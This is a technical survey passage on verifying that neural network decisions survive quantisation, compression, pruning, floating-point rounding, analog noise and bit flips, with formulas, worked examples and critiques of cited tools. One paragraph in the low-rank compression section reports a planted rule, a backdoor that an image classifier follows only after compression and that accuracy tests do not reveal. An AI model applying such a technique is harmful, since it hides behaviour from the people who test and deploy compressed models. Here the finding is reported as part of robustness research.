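| 2 × 512 | 669,700 | 32.4 (1) | 8.99 (50) | 2.39 (128) |
| 4 × 1,024 | 3,963,000 | 226 (0) | 226 (0) | 6.20 (27) |

Every method performs worse on deeper networks, but the linear formulas decline the least. They took 1.4 seconds per task on the smallest network and about 4.6 minutes on the largest. Some tasks may remain unproved because the claim to be proved is false.

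Joint tracking does not always prove more tasks than separate bounds. On an ACAS Xu network at 4 bits, with the smallest input region, separate bounds proved 15 of 25 tasks and the linear formulas proved none. At 4 bits, the half-step rounding errors added in every layer are large and accumulate, whereas the grid's maximum value keeps the quantised network's own range small. At 10 bits, the linear formulas proved 25 tasks and separate bounds proved none.

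When tracking fails, QEBVerif encodes both networks and the error bound as an exact mixed-integer linear program, so the method is complete if the solver has enough time. Zhang, Song and Sun tested the full procedure on 2,700 tasks, using one ACAS Xu network and the four smaller MNIST networks at 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits. Tracking alone proved 60.19% of the tasks. Adding the exact program, with a limit of one hour per task, raised the share proved or disproved to 85.67%. Giving the solver the difference intervals from tracking raised it to 88.59%.

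### When does a small error keep the decision?

For classifiers, QEBVerif bounds the error of a single logit, that of the class the original network predicts. This bound does not guarantee that the quantised network makes the same decision. If the original logits are 5 and 4 and the quantised ones are 5 and 5.5, the first logit has zero error, but the quantised network predicts the second class.

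If instead every logit moves by less than ε, the decision stays the same when the original margin is at least 2ε, as in the last-layer formula. For a region of inputs, the margin must be that large at every point, and showing this requires a separate proof about the original network. The smallest error bound in the MNIST tests was 1, so even a version covering all the logits would have needed a margin of 2 throughout the region.

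A verifier could avoid part of this loss by tracking the error in the margin as a single output, so that errors shared by the two logits cancel.

*A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (2020) presents software that bounds a network's rounding error and finds the lowest precision at which that error cannot close the gap between the two highest scores. A network that separates its classes clearly can therefore run at very low precision. The result depends on the gap, which is known for a given input but not for future inputs.

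### Agreement on every possible input

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, handle unseen inputs by checking the quantised network's lead, its highest logit minus its second highest, at run time. For each class c, they compute a threshold d, which is the largest lead with which the quantised network can choose c while the original network chooses another class. This maximum covers every input whose values lie between 0 and 1, including inputs that don't resemble real data. If the quantised network later chooses c with a lead above d, the original network would have chosen c too, so it doesn't need to be run.

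The tool CoMPAQt finds the threshold with a mixed-integer linear program that encodes both networks. Rounding to b bits turns each neuron's output into a step function, and representing the steps exactly takes b on/off variables per neuron. CoMPAQt encloses the step function between two parallel lines, half a step above and half a step below the unrounded value, which leaves one or two on/off variables per neuron. Like QEBVerif, it also bounds the difference between each neuron and its counterpart in the other network, and it adds these bounds to the program as constraints. In a test on one small network, removing both the enclosing lines and these difference constraints made the thresholds about 12 times larger on average.

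One constraint in the published encoding is slightly too strict because it caps a neuron's rounded value at the largest value the neuron can have before rounding. If that value is 0.6 steps, rounding gives one full step, which the constraint excludes. Raising the cap by half a step would fix this, and a positive lower limit would have to be lowered by the same amount. The excluded cases lie at the extremes of each neuron's range, so the correction would probably change the thresholds little, but the proof of soundness does not hold without it.

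The table compares the share of test inputs whose lead exceeds the threshold with the share on which the two networks actually agree. Adult and Credit are tabular datasets of personal information, from which the networks predict income and loan default respectively. "2 × 50" means two hidden layers of 50 neurons each.

| Network | 8 bits: certified / agree | 12 bits: certified / agree | 16 bits: certified / agree |
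|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2 × 50 | 64.05% / 98.69% | 96.27% / 99.94% | 99.67% / 99.99% |
| Credit, 2 × 50 | 80.75% / 99.82% | 99.04% / 99.99% | 99.9% / 100% |
| MNIST, 2 × 50 | 13.95% / 98.66% | 90.98% / 99.91% | 99.42% / 99.99% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 15.0% / 99.03% | 94.86% / 99.92% | 99.62% / 99.99% |

The gap at 8 bits on MNIST is very large, and looseness in the program is only one possible cause. The two networks may disagree most on an image that looks like static, which would then set the threshold for every digit. Even an exact threshold would reject the many inputs on which the networks agree but the quantised network's top class has only a small lead. The experiments do not separate these causes.

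For an uncertified input, CoMPAQt can move to a network with more bits, and finally to the original. The answer then always matches the original's, and the multiplications take 3.8 times less computation on average than running the original alone. On the fully connected MNIST network, starting at 8 bits took as much computation as running at 14.6 bits throughout, while starting at 12 bits took only as much as running at 13.3. Starting at 8 bits took more because so few inputs were certified at that level that the extra runs outweighed the savings.

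Rare disagreements can matter when each decision affects later ones. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen simulated 10,000 aircraft encounters of 300 seconds each, using small networks trained for collision avoidance. On average, the paths flown with 8-bit networks differed from the original's by 72,104 feet (almost 14 miles), and even those flown with 16-bit networks differed by 4,669 feet. With CoMPAQt the difference was zero. These networks have two hidden layers of 25 neurons, and no network in the study has more than a few layers, because a proof over all inputs is so demanding.

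### The probability that rounding changes a decision

Another way to choose a precision in advance is to treat rounding errors as random and bound the chance that they change the decision. *Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning* (2016) gives an explicit formula for a linear classifier, which chooses between two classes by the sign of z = w·x + b. Let Δx be the quantisation step of the inputs and Δw that of the weights and the bias. The probability p that the quantised and original decisions differ satisfies

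p ≤ (1/24) · ( Δx² ‖w‖² E[1/z²] + Δw² E[(‖x‖² + 1)/z²] ),

where E is the average over inputs.

An error spread evenly over one step Δ has variance Δ²/12. If the errors are independent and we ignore products of two errors, the variances add up, and the error in z has variance (Δx²‖w‖² + Δw²(‖x‖² + 1))/12. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that this error exceeds |z| in size is at most its variance divided by z². Only half of these errors point towards the other class, so the probability that the decision changes is at most (Δx²‖w‖² + Δw²(‖x‖² + 1))/(24z²).

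Suppose an input has 100 features, all equal to 1 and stored exactly, and z = 2. With a weight step of 1/8, roughly what 4 bits give for weights between −1 and 1, the bound on p is 1.6%. If the errors were Gaussian, the true probability would be about 2 in 100 million. The bound is loose because Chebyshev's inequality assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. No worst-case proof exists for this step, because 101 errors of 1/16 could together move z by 6.3, which is more than 2. With a step of 1/128, roughly 8 bits, the errors could move z by at most 0.39, so the decision cannot change, but the bound on p is still 0.006%.

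A more serious problem is that the average of 1/z² over inputs is infinite, and the bound vacuous, if inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the decision boundary, as continuous data usually can. An average over a finite sample is always finite, even when the true average is not, but it depends heavily on the few inputs nearest the boundary. Capping each input's probability at one half before averaging would solve this.

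Sakr, Kim and Shanbhag (2017), in *Analytical Guarantees on Numerical Precision of Deep Neural Networks*, bound the accuracy of deep networks at limited precision. They compute the bounds by back-propagation, the standard algorithm for finding derivatives, and use them to choose a precision without simulating each candidate. The role of the derivatives is easy to see from the linear case. If D is the gap between the predicted class's logit and a rival's, small weight errors change D by roughly the sum of each error times the derivative of D with respect to that weight. The same argument then bounds the chance that the rival wins by

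(Δw²/24) · (sum of the squared derivatives) / D²,

and adding this up over all rivals covers every possible change of class. Rounded activations contribute a similar term.

In a deep network the formula is only a first-order approximation, because it uses slopes at the original weights and ignores any neurons that switch on or off. It also assumes that rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, but in a finished network they are fixed, so the same errors affect every input. The formula can show that 6 bits will probably be enough and 4 probably will not, but it cannot show that a particular 6-bit network makes the same decisions as the original. In a keynote, Shanbhag (2020) complained that most research on reduced precision relied on heuristics and gave no guarantee of accuracy, and by that standard even an approximate formula is an advance.

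### Error bounds for post-training quantisation

Engineers usually quantise large language models after training, with algorithms that choose the rounding to suit a sample of inputs, the calibration set. OPTQ, one of the most widely used, rounds a layer's weights one after another and adjusts the remaining weights to cancel as much of the error on the calibration set as possible. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025) proves bounds on the error that remains in each layer for OPTQ and a newer algorithm, Qronos.

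One bound for OPTQ limits the 2-norm of the error, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It relates this error to the structure of the calibration data and helps explain why processing the features in a suitable order improves the result. A second bound limits every entry of the error, but it applies only to a version of OPTQ that rounds up or down at random. Bounds for random rounding usually hold only with high probability.

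The difference between the norms matters for decisions. Suppose that the error of one last-layer logit over 1,000 calibration inputs has a 2-norm of at most 3. The typical error is then below 0.1, but the error could still be 3 on one input and zero on the others, which could change a decision that has a margin of 2. If instead every logit has an error of at most 0.2 on every input, all decisions with a margin above 0.4 are safe. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* gives this as a reason for wanting the entry-wise bound, since a language model's most probable next word is the one with the highest logit.

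In earlier layers, even an entry-wise error bound does not guarantee that the decision is kept, because later layers can enlarge the error and add their own. Qronos has better bounds than OPTQ because it reduces the part of the error that arises when a quantised layer receives its inputs from other quantised layers. Even with smaller errors in each layer, a proof about the final decision requires bounding the accumulated error and comparing it with the margin.

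The bounds also concern the error on the calibration inputs. Once the algorithm has finished, an engineer can measure that error directly and check whether any decision has changed. The theorems are more useful beforehand, for predicting how the error depends on the number of bits and for comparing algorithms. A guarantee for new inputs would need an assumption about how they resemble the calibration data.

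An error bound is more directly useful when the network is a controller, whose output is a quantity such as a steering angle. *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (2023) takes the largest error a controller can tolerate and automatically chooses a precision for each operation so that the error provably stays within that limit. The chosen precisions must also prevent overflow, where a result is too large for its format. For a classifier, the tolerable error depends on the margin, so it varies between inputs.

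### Low-rank compression and pruning

Low-rank compression of the last layer has an exact formula. Any weight matrix W is a sum of components σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are vectors of length 1 and the strengths σᵢ decrease. Compression to rank k keeps the first k components. If z is the vector of features entering the layer, and δ is a vector with 1 for the correct class, −1 for its strongest rival and 0 elsewhere, then Evans and Tanner show that the gap between these two logits shrinks by

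s = sum over i > k of σᵢ (δ·uᵢ)(vᵢ·z).

The rival overtakes the correct class if s exceeds the original margin. Discarding a component leaves the margin unchanged if the features are orthogonal to vᵢ, or if the component affects both logits equally, so that δ·uᵢ is zero. Contributions of opposite sign can also cancel. Proving that the decision survives requires repeating the calculation for every rival, because compression may help a class that originally ranked third.

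The formula gives a bound for inputs that are not yet known. No discarded component is stronger than σₖ₊₁, and δ has length √2, so s is at most √2 · σₖ₊₁ · ‖z‖. If σₖ₊₁ is 0.1 and the features have length 20, every decision with a margin above 2.83 stays the same. The engineer can check this for each new input from its features and original margin, or calculate in advance which ranks are safe for a given margin.

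When compression affects several layers, Evans and Tanner use their margin-Lipschitz theorem. They tested it by pruning ResNet18, an image classifier, and following one image with an original margin of 2.55. The last column gives √2 times the estimated Lipschitz constant, about 564, times the size of the weight change. If this product is less than 2.55 and the constant is correct, the theorem guarantees that the decision stays the same.

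| Weights pruned | Margin after pruning | Size of weight change | Loss of margin that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.55 | 0.0020 | 1.61 |
| 11% | 2.55 | 0.0168 | 5.40 |
| 12% | 2.55 | 0.0135 | 10.76 |
| 16% | 1.23 | 0.0726 | 57.77 |
| 17% | −2.83 | 0.0914 | 72.87 |

The bound guarantees the decision for pruning up to 10%, and the decision flips at 17%. These percentages make the bound look tighter than it is, because the weight change grows 46-fold between them. The bound covers a weight change of at most 0.0032, but the pruned network kept its decision after a change of 0.0726, about 23 times as large. Looseness in the bound may not explain the whole gap, since pruning need not change the weights in the most damaging direction.

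The figures for 11% are inconsistent. A weight change of 0.0168 would give a bound of about 13.4, not 5.40, and would mean that the change shrinks between 11% and 12%, which would be odd. A change of 0.0068 would fit both the bound and the trend, so the 1 in 0.0168 is probably a misprint for 0. The bound fails to cover this row either way.

The limit is an estimate because it depends on a local slope, although Evans and Tanner call it a provable threshold. Running each pruned network on this one image had already shown whether it kept its decision. The theorem would add to that result only if the constant were proved, because it would then cover every other weight change of the same size.

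Evans and Tanner applied the same ideas to Microsoft's language model Phi-2. They replaced the later layers with their local linear approximation and estimated the smallest weight change that would alter the output. By this estimate, compression from the full rank of 2,560 to about 1,900 leaves the outputs of the validation samples unchanged. The margin-Lipschitz bound, which again relies on an estimated constant, allows compression only to about 2,100. They describe the linear estimate as a tool for studying sensitivity, not a formal certificate. Like their exact formula, it depends on which new output they choose. The estimates suggest that later layers are more sensitive than earlier ones, which agrees with their compression experiments.

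Someone who controls the training can plant a rule that a network follows only after it is compressed. Evans and Tanner did this with low-rank compression. In one image classifier, reducing the last layer from rank 10 to rank 8 raised the planted rule's success rate from 10% to 96%. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, so measuring it on the compressed network would not reveal the rule.

### Rounding in the arithmetic itself

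Even in an uncompressed network, floating-point arithmetic rounds the result of almost every operation. CoMPAQt, like most verifiers, treats the original network's values as exact real numbers. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit the differences between rounded and exact values, but one might hope that looser certificates have enough slack to absorb them.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this hope for certificates against changes in the input. The certifier multiplies the largest allowed input change by a Lipschitz constant and checks that the result is smaller than the margin. Others had formally verified its code, and it calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. Murray still found pairs of inputs that a network running in 32-bit floating point classifies differently, even though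 the decision had been certified as safe. The inputs in each pair were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart. In 16-bit floating point, the distances were roughly ten thousand times larger, up to 0.009.

Murray's search found no false certificates for test images on three ordinarily trained networks at the distances researchers normally certify. The search is incomplete, so this is only evidence that none exist. False certificates did appear when Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and gave the output layer biases that cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic, the logits hardly change. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail in the hidden layer's outputs before the biases cancel.

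The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images for input changes of up to 0.3, but Murray found differently classified images within that distance of 24 of them. Similar changes to other networks produced 204 false certificates (2.5% of those issued) for clothing images and 370 (7.9%) for small colour photographs.

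Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant, and a larger constant cannot account for rounding. Murray instead keeps the exact network's constant and separately bounds how far the floating-point outputs can differ from the exact ones, for every input within the allowed distance. The margin must exceed the sum of the two effects. The proof also needs conditions that rule out overflow.

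The certifier must also avoid underestimating its constant. Murray uses Gram iteration, which approaches the largest singular value from above, rather than power iteration, which approaches it from below, and adds an allowance for rounding errors. A proof assistant checked the theory, but the program that applies it is unverified.

The repaired certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found and still took only milliseconds per input. It lost few correct certificates on most networks, but more on the colour photographs. Comparing the network's outputs with a more precise 64-bit run before deployment recovered most of those. The theory applies to ReLU and other activations that floating point evaluates exactly, but not to sigmoid or tanh.

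Murray's certificates concern changes to the input, but the repair suggests that a certificate against weight noise would have to bound the floating-point error for every network in the perturbation set, not only for the trained weights. For ordinary 32-bit networks, this error should take up little of the margin, because a single operation has a relative rounding error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸, tens of thousands of times smaller than half an 8-bit quantisation step relative to the weights' range. In 16-bit floating point, the relative error can reach 0.05%, only four times smaller than that half-step, so rounding may take up a noticeable part of the margin.

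## What probability of error follows from a model of random noise?

A worst-case certificate has to cover the case where every weight error favours the wrong class. Random errors almost never all do so. Most of them cancel, so a network can usually withstand larger random errors than adversarial ones, if its users accept a small probability of failure. That probability is easy to calculate for errors in the last layer and much harder for errors in earlier layers. The worked examples below use invented numbers for illustration.

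### Gaussian noise in the last layer

Suppose that every last-layer weight receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and that the features z are exact. The gap between the correct logit and the logit of class j then changes by a sum of independent Gaussian terms, one for each weight of the two classes. Such a sum is itself Gaussian, with variance 2σ²‖z‖₂², where ‖z‖₂ is the length of the feature vector. Class j therefore overtakes the correct class with a probability of exactly

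Q( γⱼ / (√2 σ‖z‖₂) ),

where γⱼ is the original gap and Q(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x.

With 512 features, all equal to 1, and a margin of 10, the worst-case formula from the second section allows each weight to move by 10/(2 × 512), or 0.0098. Under random noise, the gap has a standard deviation of 32σ. For a one-in-a-million chance of a flip, the margin must equal 4.75 standard deviations, so σ can reach 0.066. At that noise level, the chance of a flip is still only one in a million, even though about 88% of the weights move further than the worst-case formula allows.

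This advantage depends on many features being active. If only one is active, little of the noise cancels, and the permitted σ is only 0.3 times the worst-case tolerance.

The formula is exact for each rival class. Adding the probabilities for all rivals gives an upper bound on the chance that the decision changes, so with nine rivals at the same distance, that chance is at most nine in a million. Doubling σ to 0.13 raises the chance for one rival from one in a million to almost 1%.

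### Noise on analog chips

Analog hardware has several sources of noise. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) distinguishes write noise, the error in programming a weight, from read noise, the later fluctuation of the stored value. It treats both as Gaussian for simplicity. *ASSERT* (2026) fits a similar model to measurements from several chips. In its model, the variance of the weight noise depends on the size of the weight, and the output of each multiplication has separate noise.

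The last-layer formula covers both. The variance of the gap is the sum of each weight's noise variance times the square of its feature, plus the variance of any output noise. If the largest weight on the phase-change chip from the first section is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05 for weights of 0.5 and 0.12 for weights of 1. In the 512-feature example, the flip probability is about 2 in 10 billion if every weight has magnitude 0.5, but about 1 in 200 if every weight has magnitude 1.

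It also matters how long an error lasts. IBM's simulation toolkit redraws output noise and short-term weight noise for each multiplication (*Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training*, 2023). Programming errors remain until the chip is reprogrammed, so errors in repeated runs are correlated, as *ASSERT* notes. If lasting errors contribute variance A to the gap and independent read noise contributes B, averaging m runs on one chip reduces the total only to A + B/m. The reduction may be even smaller, because *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) finds that 1/f noise dominates the read noise of phase-change devices. This noise fluctuates slowly, so successive reads are not independent.

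Splitting each weight over two cells can average out some of the noise. *Closed-Form Optimal Weight Splitting for Matrix-Vector Multiply on Noisy In-Memory Accelerators* (2026) considers a pair in which one cell counts b times as much as the other. If the two outputs have independent noise of equal variance, the noise variance relative to the signal is proportional to (1 + b²)/(1 + b)². This factor is 0.5 for b = 1 and 0.89 for b = 16, so a larger b allows finer weight values but loses most of the noise reduction. The formula assumes that the noise does not depend on the stored value, which is not strictly true of real devices, so the paper checks its predictions against a fuller device simulation.

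The steep dependence on noise strength also appears in simulations of large networks. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) simulates ViT-B/16, an image classifier, on phase-change memory one day after programming. With 8-bit output converters, the unmodified network classified 44% of images correctly, compared with 82.5% after the paper's corrections. When all device noise was halved, the unmodified network came close to its digital accuracy.

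A Gaussian model does not cover analog cells stuck at one value, because each stuck cell makes one large error instead of many small ones. These faults need a discrete model like the one for bit flips below. In simulations with *NeuroSim V1.5* (2025), stuck cells reduced accuracy more than device variation or drift did.

### Why earlier layers are harder

After passing through a ReLU, Gaussian noise is no longer Gaussian and no longer has mean zero. Suppose 100 neurons receive inputs just below zero, each with independent noise of standard deviation s, and each feeds a rival logit with weight 0.1. The neurons contribute nothing without noise, but with it each outputs about 0.4s on average, so the rival logit rises by an average of about 4s, with a standard deviation of only about 0.6s. *Noisy Machines* (2020) reports this effect in LeNet, a small image classifier, where the systematic part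 of the error grows with noise entirely because of the ReLUs.

When noisy weights are multiplied together, ignoring the product of their errors can overestimate or underestimate the flip probability. In the two-weight network, with margin w₁w₂ − 0.25 and noise of σ = 0.15 on each weight, this approximation gives 0.02%, but the true value is about 0.0003%. If instead the correct logit is fixed at 1.75 and w₁w₂ is the rival logit, the margin is again 0.75 and the approximation again gives 0.02%, but the true value is about 0.1%.

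Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, use this kind of approximation for networks with leaky ReLUs. They replace the network with its first-order expansion around the original weights and input. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise and J the table of derivatives of the outputs, the outputs are then Gaussian with covariance JΣJᵀ. For independent weight noise of equal size, the chance that a rival overtakes is approximately

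Q( D / (σ‖∇D‖₂) ),

where D is the gap between the two logits and ∇D lists its derivatives with respect to all the noisy weights. In the last layer, this reduces to the exact formula above.

Adams and Venturi call the expansion exact as long as no neuron switches between its two slopes. This is true if only one layer is noisy. If several layers are noisy, or one layer and the input, products of the noise terms remain even when no neuron switches. The result is an estimate, not a bound. Sakr and colleagues' precision formula, which uses the same derivatives, has a similar weakness. *Generalized Depthwise-Separable Convolutions for Adversarially Robust and Efficient Neural Networks* (2021) applies that formula to compression errors and calls it a heuristic, because one of the formula's assumptions does not hold there.

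In *Analytical Uncertainty Propagation in Neural Networks* (2025), Jungmann and colleagues also propagate uncertainty through derivatives and claim provably correct results. But the uncertainty is in the input and, as Adams and Venturi note, the weights stay fixed, so the guarantee does not cover weight noise.

### Tail bounds for deep networks

A rigorous bound for several noisy layers has to control the noise before it passes through the ReLUs. The spectral recursion from the second section can do this, because it needs only a limit on the spectral norm of each layer's noise. In the worst case, this norm grows in proportion to the layer's width h. But if the errors are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ, a standard result about random matrices shows that the norm exceeds σ(2√h + t) with probability at most e^(−t²/2).

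In the earlier hypothetical network with four layers of 128 × 128 weights, the exact recursion gave a worst-case guarantee for changes of up to about 0.00009 per weight. A failure probability of one in four million per layer gives t = 5.5, and the guarantee then holds for σ up to about 0.0004. With a probability of at least 99.9999%, the noisy network keeps its decision on every input of length 10 whose margin is at least 5. This guarantee is proven under the noise model, but it is still very conservative because it depends on the product of norms.

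*Noise-Resilient Designs for Optical Neural Networks* (2023) uses a similar argument for Gaussian noise added to the signals in a network. It gives each layer an error limit and a small probability of exceeding it. If the noise is independent between layers, multiplying the layers' probabilities of staying within their limits gives a lower bound on the probability that the total error stays within the sum of the limits. Noise on the signals has the same strength for every input, so the bound holds for all inputs. The error from weight noise grows with the values the weights multiply, so the calculation above has to fix the length of the input.

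### Random failures of neurons

A noisy component may also fail completely. *When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) bounds the effect of a given number of failed neurons in each layer. The networks it considers have activations between 0 and 1, so a failed neuron changes its own output by at most 1. Each later layer can multiply the error by at most the product of its number of working neurons, their largest weight and the Lipschitz constant of the activation function. The bound holds for any choice of failed neurons, including the most damaging one.

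Their version for faulty weights appears to contain a mistake. It subtracts the number of faulty weights from the number of neurons that pass on earlier errors, but a neuron with one faulty weight still passes on errors through its other weights. With a single faulty weight into the output, the formula leaves out every fault in earlier layers.

The worst-case bound for neurons also limits the probability of error once the failure rate is known. Suppose the last hidden layer has 100 neurons, each of which can change the gap between two logits by at most 0.1, and the margin is 1.1. The decision stays the same after any ten failures. If neurons fail independently with probability 1%, the probability that more than ten fail is about 6 in a billion.

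El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit*, calculate the effect of random failures directly. They prove that approximating even the mean error to within a constant is NP-hard for general networks, so they restrict themselves to wide, smooth ones in which neighbouring neurons compute similar things. If neurons fail with a small probability p, the variance of the output error is then approximately

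p · (sum over neurons of the squared first-order effect of removing each one).

An output's variance is about p if it relies on a single neuron and about p/n if it averages n equal neurons. Chebyshev's inequality uses the mean and variance to bound the probability of a large error.

The theorem is stronger than a plain first-order estimate because it also bounds the terms that the approximation leaves out. But that bound requires limits on the network's derivatives, and the certification algorithm takes a guess at the network's complexity as an input. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also say that the expansion fails for ReLUs. In a test that ordered small sigmoid networks by dropout, a training method that randomly switches neurons off, the predicted variance misordered only 3.6% of pairs, while predictions from spectral norms misordered 25% to 32%. The paper reports that the theory also predicts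 the size of the error in VGG16, but VGG16 uses ReLUs, so this result is empirical.

To reduce the failure probability further, they run R independent copies of the network and take the median output. They state that this multiplies the failure probability by e^(−R), which is too optimistic. If each copy fails with probability just under one third, the limit their algorithm allows, the median of 21 copies can still fail about 5.6% of the time. The failure probability falls exponentially in R, but much more slowly than they state.

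### Adding up safe boxes of weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a network drawn from this distribution behaves safely for every input in a region. The method doesn't require smoothness or small noise. The distribution in the paper describes uncertainty left over from training, but the same mathematics applies if it describes hardware noise.

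The method looks for boxes of weights in which every network is safe. It draws weights at random, builds a box around them and uses interval arithmetic to bound the output for all weights in the box and all inputs in the region. If the whole output range is safe, it keeps the box. For boxes that do not overlap,

P(safe) ≥ P(box 1) + P(box 2) + … .

For independent Gaussian weights, the probability of a box is the product of each weight's probability of lying in its interval. The method uses random draws only to choose where to look for boxes, so the bound is proven and needs no confidence level. The original 2020 method gave only this lower bound. The 2025 framework adds an upper bound by finding boxes in which every network is unsafe and subtracting their probabilities from 1.

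Extra boxes tighten the bound for the two-weight network with σ = 0.15. The network is safe whenever both weights exceed 0.5, so the probability of failure is at most 0.086%. Another safe box has w₁ between 0.35 and 0.5 and w₂ above 0.72, because 0.35 × 0.72 exceeds 0.25. Adding this box and its mirror image lowers the bound to 0.004%. More boxes would bring it closer to the true probability of about 0.0003%.

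A few boxes cover almost all the probability when there are only two weights. With 100,000 independent Gaussian weights, a single centred box must extend about 5.3σ either side of the mean in every weight to contain 99% of the probability, and 4.5σ to contain half. A box that extends only 2σ has a probability of about 10^(−2022), so adding up many small boxes is infeasible. The method therefore has to prove that a very large box is safe, including its corners, where all the errors are extreme at once.

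Enclosing the noise in a box and applying the worst-case bound gives up most of the benefit of the noise being random. In the 512-feature example, a box that misses at most one draw in a million must extend 6.1σ either side of zero for each of the 1,024 weights. The worst-case tolerance of 0.0098 then allows σ up to only 0.0016, while the direct Gaussian calculation allows up to 0.066.

The method can still give useful bounds if the weight distribution is narrow. Wicker and colleagues obtained a lower bound of about 0.8 from a single box for a collision-avoidance network with 125 hidden neurons that was trained to be robust. On MNIST, ordinarily trained networks with one hidden layer had lower bounds above 0.7 at every width tested, when each pixel could also vary by 0.001. The bounds were much weaker for deeper networks. Wicker and colleagues also bound the average prediction over all weights,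 but this is less relevant to a chip, which uses one noisy set of weights at a time.

### The variance caused by bit errors

For random bit flips, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive the exact mean squared error of a single neuron before its activation function. Its inputs are x, its weights w are B-bit signed integers, and each bit flips independently with probability p. The result is

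p(1 − p) · (4^B − 1)/3 · ‖x‖₂² + p² · (sum of xᵢ(1 + 2wᵢ))².

The first term is the variance. A bit with place value V contributes p(1 − p)V², which sums to 21,845 p(1 − p) over the bits of an 8-bit weight. The second term is the square of the mean error, which is not zero because flips on average pull every weight slightly towards −½.

The mean and variance give a rigorous but loose bound for the last layer. In the 512-feature example with a margin of 10, if the stored integer 127 represents a weight of 1 and the bit error rate is 1 in 10,000, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits the chance that a given rival overtakes to 0.14%. Counting flips gives a far tighter bound. A single flip changes the gap by at most 128/127, so at least ten of the 8,192 bits in the two classes' weights must flip, which has a probability of about 2 in 100 million.

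The variance is even less useful for floating-point weights, because flips in the top exponent bit make it enormous even at an error rate of one in a billion. Bacellar and colleagues also leave infinities and undefined values out of their calculation. A bound for such weights should instead use the probability that any top exponent bit flips.

Bacellar and colleagues extend the analysis to many layers by assuming that each layer multiplies the squared error from earlier layers by the same factor and adds the same amount of new error. With depth, the squared error levels off if the factor is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. They present this as a simplified model, so it helps compare designs but does not certify a particular network.

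### From single-flip proofs to a failure probability

The first section combined a bit error rate with a proof that no single flip changes the decision. The same reasoning works when some flips do change it. Suppose that exhaustive testing or a verifier has shown which of a network's N stored bits can change a given decision when flipped alone, and that these unsafe bits make up a share u. If each bit flips independently with probability p, the decision can change only if an unsafe bit flips or if at least two bits flip. The failure probability is therefore at most

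uNp + (Np)²/2.

For a network with 800,000 bits, of which 0.1% are unsafe, the calculation gives:

| Bit error rate | Unsafe bit flips | Two or more flips | Bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |

Below an error rate of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, most of the bound comes from the 800 unsafe bits, so protecting them with error-correcting memory would improve it considerably. Above that rate, most of the bound comes from multiple flips, and only a proof about pairs of flips would improve it much.

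The unsafe share u must itself be proved, because using an estimate for u makes the final figure an estimate too. *DeepVigor+* (2024), for example, combines analysis with simulation to estimate a similar quantity, the probability that a fault in a particular bit, neuron or layer causes an error. *RACE-AIMC* (2026) certifies an analog accelerator statistically from held-out hardware runs instead of relying on a noise model. The next section explains this approach.

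The weakest assumption in this calculation is that bits flip independently. Bacellar and colleagues warn that real memory also has bursts of errors, failed word lines and upsets that affect several bits. Suppose that 1% of upsets also flip a neighbouring bit. At an upset rate of 10⁻⁹ per bit, such a pair occurs with probability about 8 × 10⁻⁶, 25 times the probability of two independent flips. Unless a proof covers neighbouring pairs, the bound rises from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to about 9 × 10⁻⁶.

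## What can be guaranteed by sampling noisy copies of the network?

The probability bounds in the previous section needed a formula for the noise and some analysis of the network. Counting changed decisions among noisy copies needs neither, so it works for a network of any size or architecture, even when bits fail in clusters. The result applies only to the kind of noise in the sample. Randomised smoothing covers every small weight change, but only for a classifier that decides by a vote over noisy copies.

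### Counting failures

Suppose that each noisy copy changes a given decision with unknown probability q, independently of the others. The number of failures in n runs then has a binomial distribution. The 95% upper limit on q is the value at which the probability of seeing no more failures than were observed is 5%. With no failures, the limit solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 and is about 3/n. With one failure it is about 4.7/n, and with five about 10.5/n.

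Showing that q is below one in a million therefore takes three million runs without a failure, or 4.7 million if one run fails. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra runs than showing a lower failure rate. At 99.9% confidence, the limit after no failures is 6.9/n, so seven million runs are enough. To cover 10,000 decisions at once with 95% confidence, the limit for each is 12.2/n, and the same noisy copies can be used to test all of them.

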